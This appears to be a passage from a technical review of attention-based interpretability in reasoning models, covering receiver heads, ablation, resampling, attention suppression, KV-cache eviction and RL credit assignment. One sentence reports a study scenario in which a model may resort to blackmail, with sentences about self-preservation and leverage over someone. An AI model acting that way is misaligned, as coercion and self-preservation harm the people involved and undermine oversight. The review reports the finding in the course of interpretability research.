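| Effect when patched (Dura and colleagues) | three per word class | 65.6% | 0% | 37.5% | 43% |
| Contribution to the answer (Gema and colleagues) | 50 | 0.401 | 0.000 | 0.358–0.402 | up to 11% |

Some of this contrast comes from the design of the studies. Nguyen et al., Dura et al. and Gema et al. chose heads by their effect on the same kind of task they later used for testing, which favours a large drop in accuracy. Bogdan et al. chose heads without reference to accuracy. They also matched their control heads by layer more strictly, while Nguyen et al. and Gema et al. drew random heads from the whole model. If those random heads came from less important layers, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the chosen heads.

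The tasks also differ. The logic problems and word problems need short, formulaic solutions, and one wrong choice can make the answer wrong. Gema and colleagues used contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, about as long as an average trace in *Thought Anchors*, but their model read this text and wrote only a short answer. A fair comparison would rank the heads of one reasoning model by kurtosis and by the other scores, then ablate the same number of heads from each ranking, using the same problems and method.

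Concentration may also be a poor guide to which heads are worth changing. In *Where CoT Reasoning Commits*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tracked how strongly each head favoured the different answer options as a model reasoned. They distinguished steadfast heads, which clearly and consistently favour one option, from wavering heads, which have no lasting favourite. Training only 30 wavering heads achieved more than 98 per cent of the performance of training the whole model, while training steadfast heads achieved much less. These categories describe preferences among answers, so a wavering head need not have low kurtosis. The test also measures how much a model can gain from changing a head, not how much it loses when the head is removed.

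### Compensation in long traces

Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a long trace gives the model many chances to correct errors and compensate for missing heads, which could explain why they had to remove so many heads. This compensation can happen within a single forward pass or across the trace. Bogdan and colleagues knew of no earlier head ablations in models that write long chains of thought, so they had no typical number for comparison.

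Several receiver heads may carry similar information within a forward pass, which is plausible because they tend to attend to the same sentences. If ten heads all attend to the same plan and later layers need only one copy of that information, ablating nine may change almost nothing. Ablating the tenth could then have a large effect, so the damage would grow faster as more heads were removed. The accuracy figures are consistent with this, since ablating the first 128 heads made no significant difference, while ablating the last 256 lowered accuracy by 21 points. Ablating heads can even improve performance, as Park and colleagues found on some tests when they ablated emergent heads in a 7B model.

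Over a whole trace, the model can correct a mistake that the ablation caused. In the base-16 trace, for example, redoing the arithmetic would probably have exposed an error in the first conversion to decimal.

If a model corrects its own errors, its final accuracy could hide much of the damage that ablation does to individual steps. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, one uncorrected error is enough to spoil the answer, and ablation raises the chance of an error at each step from 1 to 2 per cent. If the model corrects none of its errors, accuracy falls from 61 to 36 per cent. If it corrects nine out of ten, accuracy falls only from 95 to 90 per cent.

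Long traces also create more opportunities for failure, because the ablation affects every token and may remove heads the model needs to check its work. If receiver heads help the model revisit earlier doubts, removing them could make it worse at correcting other errors. Which effect is stronger could differ between easy and hard problems.

An ablated model could compensate for the missing heads within the forward pass or by correcting its errors as it writes. To separate the two, researchers can give it a trace that the intact model wrote and measure how its prediction changes at every token. The ablated model doesn't write the text in this test, so it can compensate only within the forward pass. If its predictions changed a lot but its accuracy in normal use stayed the same, self-correction would be the likely reason its accuracy didn't fall. It would then probably also write longer traces,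 with more rechecking.

### Removing a head and removing its attention to a sentence

Even a large drop in accuracy in a well-controlled experiment would not show that attention to broadcasting sentences matters. Ablating a head removes everything it writes, including information from the prompt, recent text and ordinary sentences. If a receiver head gives broadcasting sentences only 5 per cent of its attention, the whole drop might come from losing information the head gets through the other 95 per cent.

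A small drop would be just as hard to interpret, since other heads can still attend to the broadcasting sentences after the receiver heads are ablated. The model could depend on those sentences without depending on any particular group of heads.

Gema and colleagues ablated heads by replacing each head's query with an average one, which comes closer to testing attention. The head still reads and writes information, but the current token no longer influences which tokens it attends to. This may leave the most interesting behaviour of receiver heads intact, because a head that attends to the same sentence from almost every later token would probably still do so with an average query.

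A more direct test would keep the receiver heads working and block only their attention to one broadcasting sentence. Let $B$ be the tokens of that sentence and $b_i$ the total weight that a head gives them from a later token $i$. Setting the scores for $B$ to minus infinity before the softmax gives the new weights

$$A'_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & j\in B\\[4pt] \dfrac{A_{ij}}{1-b_i} & j\notin B\end{cases}$$

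The weights still add up to one, so the rest of the text receives more attention than before. If the sentence's original weight $b_i$ is 0.05, the other weights rise only mildly, by about 5 per cent. If it is 0.9, they rise tenfold, and the head's output may be unlike anything it normally produces. To avoid this, a researcher could keep the original weights and replace the sentence's value vectors with average ones, so that the head still attends to the sentence but receives no specific information from it.

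The test should compare blocking the broadcasting sentence in receiver heads with two controls. The first would block an ordinary sentence of similar length and position in the same heads, to show whether the effect depends on which sentence is blocked. The second would block the broadcasting sentence in other heads from the same layers, to show whether the effect depends on which heads are used. All three should remove a similar amount of attention, because otherwise the receiver heads could appear more important only because they lost more. The attention suppression method of Bogdan and colleagues blocks a sentence in every head at once, so it can't compare receiver heads with other heads.

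Researchers can identify a broadcasting sentence only from the text that follows it, so they would have to start with finished traces. They could cut a trace some distance after the sentence, have the model write the rest many times with and without blocking the receiver heads' attention to that sentence, and compare the final answers. They could also measure how the block changes token predictions on the original text, where the model can't correct itself. If the block had little effect on either measure but ablating the whole heads still lowered accuracy, the model would be relying on those heads for something other than their attention to broadcasting sentences.

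## Does a highly attended sentence influence what follows?

Sentences with high receiver-head scores tend to affect later text more than other sentences do, but the tendency is weak. Bogdan and colleagues measured a sentence's effect by having the model replace it and continue from there, and separately by hiding it from all later tokens. Sentences' attention rankings correlated at about .2 with their rankings by either measure. In the trace they examined most closely, the sentence that most affected the answer is not among the attention peaks they list.

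### Why a large weight can have a small effect

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on both the attention weight and the length of the vector the head reads from the token. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2.

Later layers can also cancel a large contribution or leave it unused, which is why Gema and colleagues score heads by how much their output favours the correct answer. Ablating 50 heads chosen this way reduced Qwen3-8B's retrieval score to zero, compared with 0.292 for heads chosen by the strongest earlier attention-based method. Ablating Gema and colleagues' heads also lowered the model's score from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which scatters facts through long texts.

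Heads in lower layers have already moved information between positions, so a head that attends to the end of one sentence may also be collecting a result from the sentence before it.

### An older dispute about attention

Researchers were already debating in 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly for recurrent networks with a single layer of attention before the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much removing the word changed the prediction. Shuffling the weights, or constructing very different ones, often gave nearly the same prediction, which makes it hard to call any one set of weights the explanation.

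In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed the most attended items from text classifiers until the decision changed. This often took many removals, and usually took fewer when they ranked the items using gradients. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights that an experimenter substitutes afterwards may be ones that no trained model would produce. They trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. This worked to some extent, but the alternative weights were less useful than the original ones when supplied to a simpler classifier. They also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether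 one wants a plausible explanation or the only possible one.

Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. They studied BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. BERT gives large weights to the special tokens that separate passages, but these tokens contribute little because their vectors are short.

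Kobayashi and colleagues' correction would work unchanged on a reasoning trace. If the corrected receiver-head scores predicted influence better, the heads probably took little information from some of the positions where the original scores peaked. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies to attention suppression because suppression also forces the model to use attention weights it did not learn.

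The negative results from 2019 are harder to apply to reasoning models. The models in those studies made one prediction from a fixed text, whereas a reasoning model makes thousands, and each one becomes part of the text for the next. A sentence can therefore determine the answer by changing what the model writes, even if no head attends to it near the end. Attention to a sentence can also affect the wording of later sentences without affecting the answer.

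### Replacing the sentence

Counterfactual importance measures how much a sentence changes the distribution of final answers. Bogdan and colleagues cut the trace just before the sentence, then let the model write a new sentence and continue to an answer. They repeat this 100 times. They also generate another 100 continuations, or rollouts, in which they keep the original sentence and resample only the text after it.

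Many replacements say almost the same thing as the original, so the method keeps only those with a different meaning. A small language model turns each sentence into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. A replacement counts as different if the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is below 0.8, which was the median in the data. If $p(a)$ is the share of rollouts that give answer $a$ after the original sentence, and $q(a)$ is the share after a different one, the counterfactual importance is

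$$I=\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one in 90 per cent of rollouts with the original sentence. If a different sentence lowers that share to 40 per cent, the importance is about 0.75. If the share falls only to 85 per cent, the importance is about 0.01. Importance is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped or harmed the solution.

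Without the filter, a sentence that the model nearly always writes would seem unimportant. Suppose that 80 of 100 replacements repeat the original, and that accuracy is again 90 per cent after these and 40 per cent after the others. Overall accuracy is then 80 per cent, and the unfiltered importance is about 0.04 instead of 0.75. The filter matters most for computations, because the model usually does the same sum again, while plans and doubts change more often. However, it leaves few rollouts for sentences that rarely change.

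Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect on the text that follows. But the model may bring up the missing idea again later, which makes the original sentence look unnecessary. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many interventions it takes to keep an idea out of the rest of the trace, which they call its resilience, and then measure importance with the idea absent. In a scenario where a model may resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience and importance. Sentences that state plans or identify leverage over someone scored higher on both.

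A model can also depend on steps that have no measurable effect under resampling. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of evaluating a Boolean expression, which combines true and false values. The answer depends on working through the expression, but a strong enough model reaches it whichever step researchers resample from, so no step changes its chance of success. According to the paper, resampling comparisons are most informative for problems at the edge of a model's ability, where the outcome varies a lot.

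### Effects on later sentences

Counterfactual importance measures a sentence's effect on the answer, but resampling can also show how one sentence affects a later one. Bogdan and colleagues compare rollouts that keep the earlier sentence with rollouts that replace it. For each group, they calculate the share of rollouts that contain the later sentence or one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it. They then subtract the share for the rollouts that replace the earlier sentence from the share for those that keep it.

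In one of their examples, the model has to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place made the model 39 percentage points more likely to write "Starting with the 4's." After the model worked out the difference as 187 − 98 = 89, it was 24 points more likely to remark that this seemed large, and several later sentences that checked or questioned the result became 16 to 28 points more likely. By contrast, adding up all the 4s made one later recheck of them 22 points less likely.

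The published pseudocode for this calculation does not filter out replacements that repeat the original sentence, so it shrinks the measured effects of sentences that the model tends to repeat. If 80 per cent of the replacements for a computation are equivalent to it, the measured effect is about a fifth of the effect of leaving it out. For a plan with 30 per cent equivalent replacements, it is about seven tenths. Plans also receive more attention than computations, so the smaller reduction in their measured effects could account for some of the correlation between attention and influence.

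### Hiding the sentence

Attention suppression leaves the text as it is and blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head. Bogdan and colleagues then compare the model's prediction at each later token with its normal prediction. If $D_i(s)$ is the KL divergence between the two predictions at token $i$ when sentence $s$ is hidden, the effect on a later sentence $t$ is

$$E_{s\to t}=\frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{i\in t}\ln D_i(s)$$

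The wording of the trace stays fixed, so sentence $s$ can't influence $t$ by causing the model to write different sentences in between. The measure is therefore closer to a direct effect than resampling is. It still includes some indirect influence, because the tokens between the two sentences also lose access to $s$ and can no longer pass on information from it through the residual stream. Information that a middle sentence states in words remains available. In the base-16 trace, the model calculates 419,430 in sentence 32 and repeats it in sentence 33, so the number is still visible when sentence 32 is hidden.

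Averaging logarithms prevents a few large changes from dominating the score, but it can produce a low score even when an important token changes completely. Suppose that hiding a sentence completely changes the prediction of one number in a later sentence of 20 tokens, with a divergence of 4, and hardly affects the other 19, with divergences of 0.0001. The average of the logarithms corresponds to a divergence of about 0.00017. A sentence in which all 20 tokens have a divergence of 0.0002 would score higher, even though almost nothing in it changed.

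The main limitation of suppression is that the model never learned to read text with a sentence missing from its attention, so some of the change in its predictions may come from the unfamiliar situation rather than the loss of the sentence's content. Evidence from text edits suggests that models treat unfamiliar material differently. Macar and colleagues found that replacement sentences resampled from the model had larger effects than sentences written by people or taken from other models or another context, which the model often ignored or overwrote. Suppression removes a sentence without replacing it, so these results don't show whether it overstates or understates influence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore used resampling to check it.

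### How well attention and influence agree

Bogdan and colleagues report Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. To rank sentences by influence, they average each sentence's effects on the sentences more than four places later. For resampling, they use absolute values, so making a later sentence less likely counts as much as making it more likely. The receiver-head scores come from the top 64 heads. The table gives averages over 20 traces.

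| Measures compared | What the correlation ranks | Mean correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Receiver-head score and resampling | Sentences | .22 | .17 to .30 |
| Receiver-head score and suppression | Sentences | .19 | .10 to .28 |
| Resampling and suppression | All pairs of sentences | .20 | .12 to .27 |
| Resampling and suppression | Pairs fewer than five sentences apart | .34 | .27 to .40 |

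The association is consistent but weak. Attention correlated positively with resampling effects in 18 of the 20 traces, and the two interventions correlated positively with each other in 19. At a correlation of .22, one ranking accounts for about 5 per cent (.22²) of the variation in the other.

If the rankings by attention and influence were related like two normally distributed variables, the more attended of two random sentences would also be the more influential about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In a trace of 140 sentences, two or three of the 14 most attended would be among the 14 most influential, compared with one or two by chance, so a researcher who used attention to find the most influential sentences would miss most of them.

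Receiver-head scores look better when compared with suppression. They agree with resampling at .22, while suppression, which intervenes on the model, agrees at .20. These figures suggest that attention weights recorded during an ordinary run predict resampling effects about as well as a method that needs an extra run of the model for every sentence.

However, the figure of .22 comes from ranking sentences, while the figure of .20 comes from ranking pairs of sentences. Each sentence's score is an average over many pairs, which cancels out some of the noise. If Bogdan and colleagues had averaged the suppression and resampling effects for each sentence before comparing them, the agreement between the two interventions might have been much higher than .20. We can't determine this from the figure of .34 either, because it covers nearby pairs, and the sentence scores leave out most of those.

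Noise in the resampling results probably lowers every correlation that uses them. With 100 rollouts in each condition, two match rates near 50 per cent differ by an average of 5.6 points through chance alone, and this difference counts as influence when absolute values are taken. If repeating the resampling experiment produced a ranking that correlated with the first at .5, and the corresponding figure for attention were .8, the correlation between noise-free rankings would be about .35. Attention would still leave almost 90 per cent of the variation in influence unexplained.

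Other properties of sentences could raise or lower the correlation. Late sentences are closer to the text that follows them, which can raise the correlation by increasing both their attention scores and their measured effects. In the comparison with suppression, length probably lowers the correlation, because hiding a long sentence removes more information, while averaging over its tokens tends to reduce its attention score.

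Distance is fairly easy to correct for. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step affects later ones, then averages these scores over all pairs of steps the same distance apart to show how quickly influence declines. A researcher could similarly divide the attention and the effect for each pair of sentences by their averages at that distance, then recompute the sentence scores. A correlation that remained after this correction would be better evidence that later text attends to influential sentences because of what they contain.

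### The base-16 trace

The trace about the number 66666 in base 16 shows how differently the methods can rank the same sentences. The model first gets 20 bits, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. The table below lists the sentences that Bogdan and colleagues single out with each method.

| Sentence | Content | Category | Result |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 12 | Decides to check the answer of 20 bits | Uncertainty management | Suppression: affects 43 and 66 |
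| 13 | Proposes converting the number to decimal | Plan generation | Resampling: highest counterfactual importance |
| 20 | "Let me compute each term:" | Plan generation | Attention peak |
| 32 | Reaches 419,430 | Active computation | Suppression: affects 46 and 59 |
| 34 | Recalls the formula for the number of bits | Fact retrieval | Attention peak |
| 42 | Recalls the earlier answer of 20 bits | Uncertainty management | Attention peak |
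| 43 | States the new answer of 19 bits | Result consolidation | Suppression: affects 65 |
| 46 | Announces a check of the calculations | Self-checking | Attention peak |
| 59 | "That seems correct." | Result consolidation | Attention peak |
| 64 | Returns to the argument for 20 bits | Uncertainty management | Attention peak |

In resampling, expected accuracy falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model settles on 20 bits, and rises sharply at sentence 13. The paper prints five alternatives that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. The two that led to the correct answer propose converting "the number", one to decimal first and the other step by step. The three that failed start on individual digits or contain only a statement that the model will think. Five examples are too few to measure anything, but they suggest that sentence 13 matters because it moves the model away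 from counting four bits for every digit.

Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 would miss this, because the model has a better method by then but hasn't yet carried it out. Attention can also miss it, since later sentences can use the decimal value without attending to the proposal that led to it.

The attention peaks divide the trace into stages. Sentence 20 starts the conversion to decimal, 34 the calculation of the number of bits, 42 the comparison with the earlier answer and 46 the recheck. Bogdan and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign that receiver heads reflect meaningful structure. But they defined the stages around the sentences with high attention, so the match is not independent evidence. A stronger test would be to have people divide the trace into stages without seeing the attention scores.

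The links found by suppression form two chains. One runs from the decision to check the first answer (12) to the new answer (43), the question of why the two differ (65) and the suggestion that leading zeros don't count (66). The other runs from the decimal value (32) to the decision to check it (46) and its confirmation (59). Shared wording could explain the link between sentences 12 and 66, because both mention leading zeros and a head that continues repeated phrases would connect them. Shared wording is less likely to explain the effect of "419,424+6=419,430" on "That seems correct.", because the two have no words in common.

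Bogdan and colleagues identified the links as local maxima in the suppression matrix. They do not report how many other local maxima there are or whether those also make sense. The first 74 sentences of the trace alone form 2,701 pairs, enough that a reader can often find a few that fit a story. The trace is also less tidy than the chain that ends at sentence 66. Sentence 68 is another argument for 20 bits, and the correct answer is still an open question in sentence 71.

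The paper notes that many of the sentences found by suppression also receive high attention. Among the examples in the table, only sentences 46 and 59 appear in both groups, and sentence 32 affects both of them in the suppression results. A receiver-head score is supposed to identify sentences that affect later text, but the sentences that do so in the suppression results (12, 32 and 43) are not among the listed attention peaks, although 43 comes immediately after one. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence that attention finds influential sentences than it first appears.

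### Checks that receive attention but rarely change the answer

Self-checking sentences are among the three kinds that receive the most attention through receiver heads, but their counterfactual importance is low. One likely reason is that they tend to come in the second half of a trace, when most rollouts may already lead to the same answer. If 97 per cent of rollouts give one answer whatever the model writes next, no single sentence can change the result much.

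A successful check also often leaves the answer unchanged, because a check should change the answer only if the first calculation contained an error. In the base-16 trace, the model announces a check in sentence 46, repeats the conversion and gets 419,430 again. Without that sentence, it might have moved on with the same number. Researchers could insert an arithmetic error before sentence 46 and measure the sentence's importance again to see whether the check matters more when there is an error to catch.

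Sentence 46 could still have a large effect on the text, since a dozen sentences of rechecking follow it. In the page-number trace, a late sentence proposing another look at the 4s in the hundreds place made a later checking sentence 43 points more likely and the final answer sentence 41 points more likely. Checking sentences can therefore receive high attention and also influence the trace.

The correlation of .22 is between attention and effects on later sentences, so it does not establish that highly attended sentences change the answer. Correlating receiver-head scores with counterfactual importance would test that directly. This second correlation could well be lower than .22 if self-checking sentences have high attention and low importance in most traces.

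### A test on legal reasoning

In the five-day project *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* (2026), JeaniceK, Matt Robbins and Johannes Taraz compared attention with effects on the answer. They asked models to decide whether the defendant was guilty in 92 invented criminal cases. They concentrated on 18 ambiguous cases, in which between three and seven of ten sampled traces ended in each verdict.

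The project resampled a 70B Llama model with 100 rollouts and found that influential sentences mainly recalled facts. Its authors suggest that a legal judgment requires the model to bring together many facts, whereas a mathematics problem depends more on choosing a sequence of steps. If so, plans may have been so important in *Thought Anchors* partly because it studied mathematics problems.

They compared attention with influence in a much smaller model, Qwen 1.5B, using five cases and ten rollouts, and found a correlation of .23. They measured attention as the average each sentence received over the whole trace, apparently without selecting receiver heads, and recent sentences dominated this average. Most of the influential sentences received less attention than average. The sentence that gave the verdict did not attend especially strongly to them either, except in a few hand-picked cases.

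The legal study's .23 is not a close replication of the .22 in *Thought Anchors*, because the two studies measured different things. The legal figure is a Pearson correlation, which uses the actual scores instead of their ranks, and it concerns effects on the verdict. It is also very imprecise. Even if the five traces provided 150 independent sentences, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about .07 to .38. With ten rollouts, the estimated probability of a verdict that is equally likely to go either way has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. Such noisy estimates of influence would probably lower the correlation.

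The project also measured dependencies between sentences in R1-Distill-Llama-8B by deleting a sentence, rather than blocking attention to it, and recording how the predictions for later sentences changed. Deletion avoids a gap in the model's attention, but it moves all later text to earlier positions and can leave references to deleted content. The strongest effects were usually on the next sentence.

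Some deletions affected more distant sentences. In a drug case, deleting sentence 3, about the legal threshold for personal use, changed the predictions for sentence 19. But both sentences contain "The prosecution says" and mention the threshold. The authors suggest that induction heads may have copied the earlier words, in which case the effect would reflect repeated phrasing more than legal reasoning. A comparison between sentence pairs that share many words and pairs that express a similar dependency in different words would help separate these explanations.

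Repetition can hide a sentence's influence as well as give a false impression of it. When the authors masked a fact in the indictment, the sentences that restated the fact changed most. Once the trace contains a restatement, the model can draw conclusions from that copy, so masking the original has little effect on those conclusions. The authors propose masking the original and all its restatements together, but did not have time to try this. The same approach would suit the base-16 trace, where 419,430 appears in nine sentences.

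They also tracked influence by stopping the trace after each sentence and comparing the model's scores for "innocent" and "guilty". In the drug case, a sentence about the large quantity and the paraphernalia moved the scores towards guilty, and the defendant's explanation for the scale and bags moved them back. This method works well when each fact bears directly on the verdict, but less well for a sentence that opens a new line of calculation, such as sentence 13 of the base-16 trace.

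The authors saw little overlap between the sentences that scored highly on their different measures, and contrasted this with the "high correlation" between resampling and masking in the original paper. That correlation was only .20 across all pairs, so the low overlap is roughly what one would expect. They also ran resampling and deletion on models of different sizes and did not calculate a correlation between the two methods' results.

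### Reasoning-focus heads and the final answer

*From Reasoning to Answer* reports that tokens in the final answer consistently attend to the reasoning trace. The paper selects heads that show this pattern and calls them reasoning-focus heads. These heads also track passages where the model reconsiders its work, and examining them makes some failures easier to interpret than averaging over all heads does.

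The paper also tests for causation with activation patching, which replaces some of the model's internal vectors with vectors from a different run. Small changes to the activations at reasoning tokens could flip the final output. This is stronger evidence than attention alone that the answer depends on information stored in the trace.

It does not show that the reasoning-focus heads carry that information, because changing the vector at a reasoning token affects every later head that reads from it, even heads that give the trace little attention overall. A researcher could test the reasoning-focus heads by supplying the changed vectors only to them, keeping the original vectors for all other heads, and checking whether the answer still flips. Repeating this with the same number of other heads from the same layers would show whether heavy attention to the trace identifies the heads that affect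 the answer.

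## Do methods that select text by attention work in practice?

Researchers have used attention to choose which tokens a model learns most from in training, which parts of a reasoning trace it keeps in memory, and which sentences to delete before publishing a trace. In training, extra credit for highly attended tokens helped more than extra credit for random ones. For memory, keeping random tokens worked as well as keeping highly attended ones if the model also kept the whole prompt. Deleting the selected sentences did more damage than deleting random ones, but attention played only a small part in the selection.

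### What attention scores cost

A single forward pass over a finished trace produces all the attention weights needed to score its sentences. Attention suppression takes another pass for each sentence, or 144 passes for a trace of 144 sentences. Resampling takes about 100 continuations per sentence, or 14,400 for the same trace, and the model generates them one token at a time. If the trace has 4,208 tokens, the average in *Thought Anchors*, and the continuations end at the same token position as the original, they average about 2,100 tokens each and total about 30 million.

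Attention scores take extra work to obtain. Fast attention software discards the attention weights as it runs, so *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* uses a separate copy of the model with slower code and records only five layers. Researchers also have to find the receiver heads first, which *Hiding in Plain Sight* does once per model, using 200 traces.

### Keeping attended text in memory

To write a new token, each head needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These vectors don't change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up 16 GB, as much as the model's parameters. At that rate, a trace of 4,208 tokens needs about 0.5 GB, and a server working on 100 of these traces at once needs about 50 GB.

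Eviction methods save memory by deleting some tokens' keys and values. An evicted token stays in the text, but the heads that lost it can no longer attend to it. A method called H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far. In each head, the score of token $i$ when the model has reached token $t$ is

$$s_i=\sum_{t'=i}^{t}A_{t'i}$$

This resembles a vertical attention score for a single token, except that it includes attention from nearby text and the model has to calculate it before the trace is finished. SnapKV, a related method, counts only the attention from the most recent tokens.

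Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Long-Decoding Inference with Reasoning-Aware Attention Sparsity*, inspected attention maps from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 problems. In 20 to 25 per cent of the maps, they found milestone tokens, which receive a lot of attention for a while before it fades permanently. They compare these tokens to lemmas in a proof. In one example, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates by working out the radius and the angle and combining them in one statement. It attends only to that statement when it writes the final answer.

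Hu and colleagues' method, RaaS, gives each token a timestamp and renews it whenever the token receives enough attention. When the cache is full, RaaS evicts the tokens with the oldest timestamps, but never the prompt. They tested it with four models on 200 questions from each of three mathematics collections. With a cache of 1,024 tokens, RaaS generally matched the accuracy of the full cache. H2O did much worse, which they attribute to old milestones that keep a high attention total after the model has stopped using them. With H2O and only 128 tokens of cache, Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost track of its reasoning, restarted repeatedly and always reached the length limit.

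Fading milestones are also a problem for the vertical attention score, because it averages over the whole rest of the trace. Suppose sentence 20 of 144 receives a weight of 0.01 from each of the first 20 sentences that count towards its score and nothing from the other 101. Its score is about 0.0017, lower than that of a sentence that receives 0.002 throughout. A sentence can therefore be essential to one stage of the reasoning and still not rank as a broadcasting sentence.

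Hu and colleagues did not compare RaaS with random eviction. In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested random eviction against four other methods, using four models and six sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming. Their version keeps the prompt and evicts other tokens at random. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems and the GPQA science questions when the cache holds about a quarter of a typical trace. R-KV combines SnapKV's score with a penalty for tokens that resemble others in the cache.

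| Tokens kept | Qwen3-4B on MATH, prompt not protected | Qwen3-4B on MATH, prompt kept | Phi-4-reasoning on GPQA, prompt not protected | Phi-4-reasoning on GPQA, prompt kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | – | 93.9 | – | 70.7 |
| Highest by SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 44.2 | 66.7 |
| Highest by R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| Most recent | 24.6 | 84.3 | 32.3 | 65.8 |
| Random | 45.9 | 87.4 | 43.4 | 67.8 |

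When the prompt could be evicted, SnapKV beat random eviction by 24 points on MATH, so attention does carry information about which text matters, though most of that information was about the prompt. Once every method kept the prompt, random eviction beat both attention-based scores. In the main comparison, where the other methods ran as released, random eviction was significantly better in 31 of 60 cases and significantly worse in one. The advantage of RaaS over H2O could therefore come largely from RaaS's rule about the prompt.

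Wang and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. Models restate what they are still using, as with 419,430 in the base-16 trace. The cache also holds several copies of each token. Qwen3-4B has eight sets of keys and values in each layer, and random eviction removes different tokens from each set. When the researchers planted a fact in a trace and kept it in only one set, the model recalled it in at most 3 per cent of trials. It recalled the fact in 60 per cent of trials with the best two sets and 99 per cent with all eight.

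Random eviction fails when a detail appears only once in the trace and the model needs it much later. In a passcode test, the model never recalled the passcode after random eviction. With SnapKV it succeeded 0.4 per cent of the time, presumably because the passcode was irrelevant to the text in between and so received little attention from it. R-KV reached 84 per cent, probably because its penalty favours tokens that differ from the rest.

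Safe eviction shows that a model can finish its solution without the evicted text. It doesn't show that the most attended sentence steers the answer, because a sentence has already shaped the text after it before it is evicted. In the base-16 trace, the model could lose sentence 13, the proposal to convert to decimal, as soon as it had done the conversion. Since random eviction is also safe, these results don't show that low attention is a good guide to what a model can drop either. A more direct test would keep the prompt and the amount of memory the same, and evict either the broadcasting sentences or ordinary sentences of similar length and position.

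### Keeping the full cache for some heads

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, selected heads instead of tokens, and selected them by their effect on the answer. Several heads in these models share one set of keys and values, so the researchers gave each set a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and mixed two versions of its output:

$$o=\alpha\,o_{\text{full}}+(1-\alpha)\,o_{\text{local}}$$

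The local version can attend only to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Reinforcement learning raised $\alpha$ where full access helped the model solve problems, while a penalty pushed every $\alpha$ towards zero. After training, the sets with the highest $\alpha$ kept their full cache, and the others kept only the first 16 tokens and the latest 64.

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, removing 40 per cent of the cache left accuracy on MATH problems at 84.6 per cent, slightly above the 83.0 per cent with the full cache. The contrast with other methods was sharpest on LongReason, a test with prompts of about 64,000 tokens:

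| R1-Distill-Llama-8B on LongReason | 40% of cache removed | 60% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heads chosen by reinforcement learning | 52.5 | 45.3 | 15.0 |
| DuoAttention (retrieval heads) | 48.8 | 35.3 | 1.5 |
| R-KV | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the full cache, the model scored 49.3. R-KV probably evicted much of the question because the prompts were so long, so its collapse fits the finding that the prompt is the fragile part of the cache.

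Du and colleagues could remove only 20 to 60 per cent of the cache with little loss, depending on the model and test. Roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the sets therefore kept full access, although the paper describes the heads that need a full cache as a small subset. Long-range attention seems to matter in a large part of the model. This agrees with the ablation experiment in *Thought Anchors*, where removing the 128 heads with the highest kurtosis made no significant difference.

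In two of three models, compressing the chosen heads also reduced accuracy more than compressing retrieval heads or random ones. In the third, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the chosen heads and the retrieval heads were about equally sensitive. The study did not measure kurtosis, but Bogdan and colleagues ranked the heads of the same Llama model by kurtosis. Comparing the two rankings would show whether receiver heads are among those that most need distant text.

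### Giving attended tokens more credit in training

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only the final answer. GRPO samples several responses to a problem and gives every token in a response the same credit, called the advantage:

$$A=\frac{r-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

where $r$ is the response's reward and the mean and standard deviation are over all responses to that problem. A token that chooses the method gets as much credit as one that completes a stock phrase. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* instead multiplies the advantage of selected tokens by 1.5. If the response is wrong, the selected tokens get a larger penalty.

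One way to select tokens is by FAI, the average attention that a token receives from later text through heads that look far back. In training, FAI covers the tokens 10 to 100 places later, and the top 40 per cent get extra credit. The other measure, windowed average attention distance (WAAD), uses the heads that look back least and measures how far back a token itself attends:

$$\text{WAAD}_t=\sum_{s\le t}\bar A^{\text{loc}}_{ts}\,\min(t-s,W)$$

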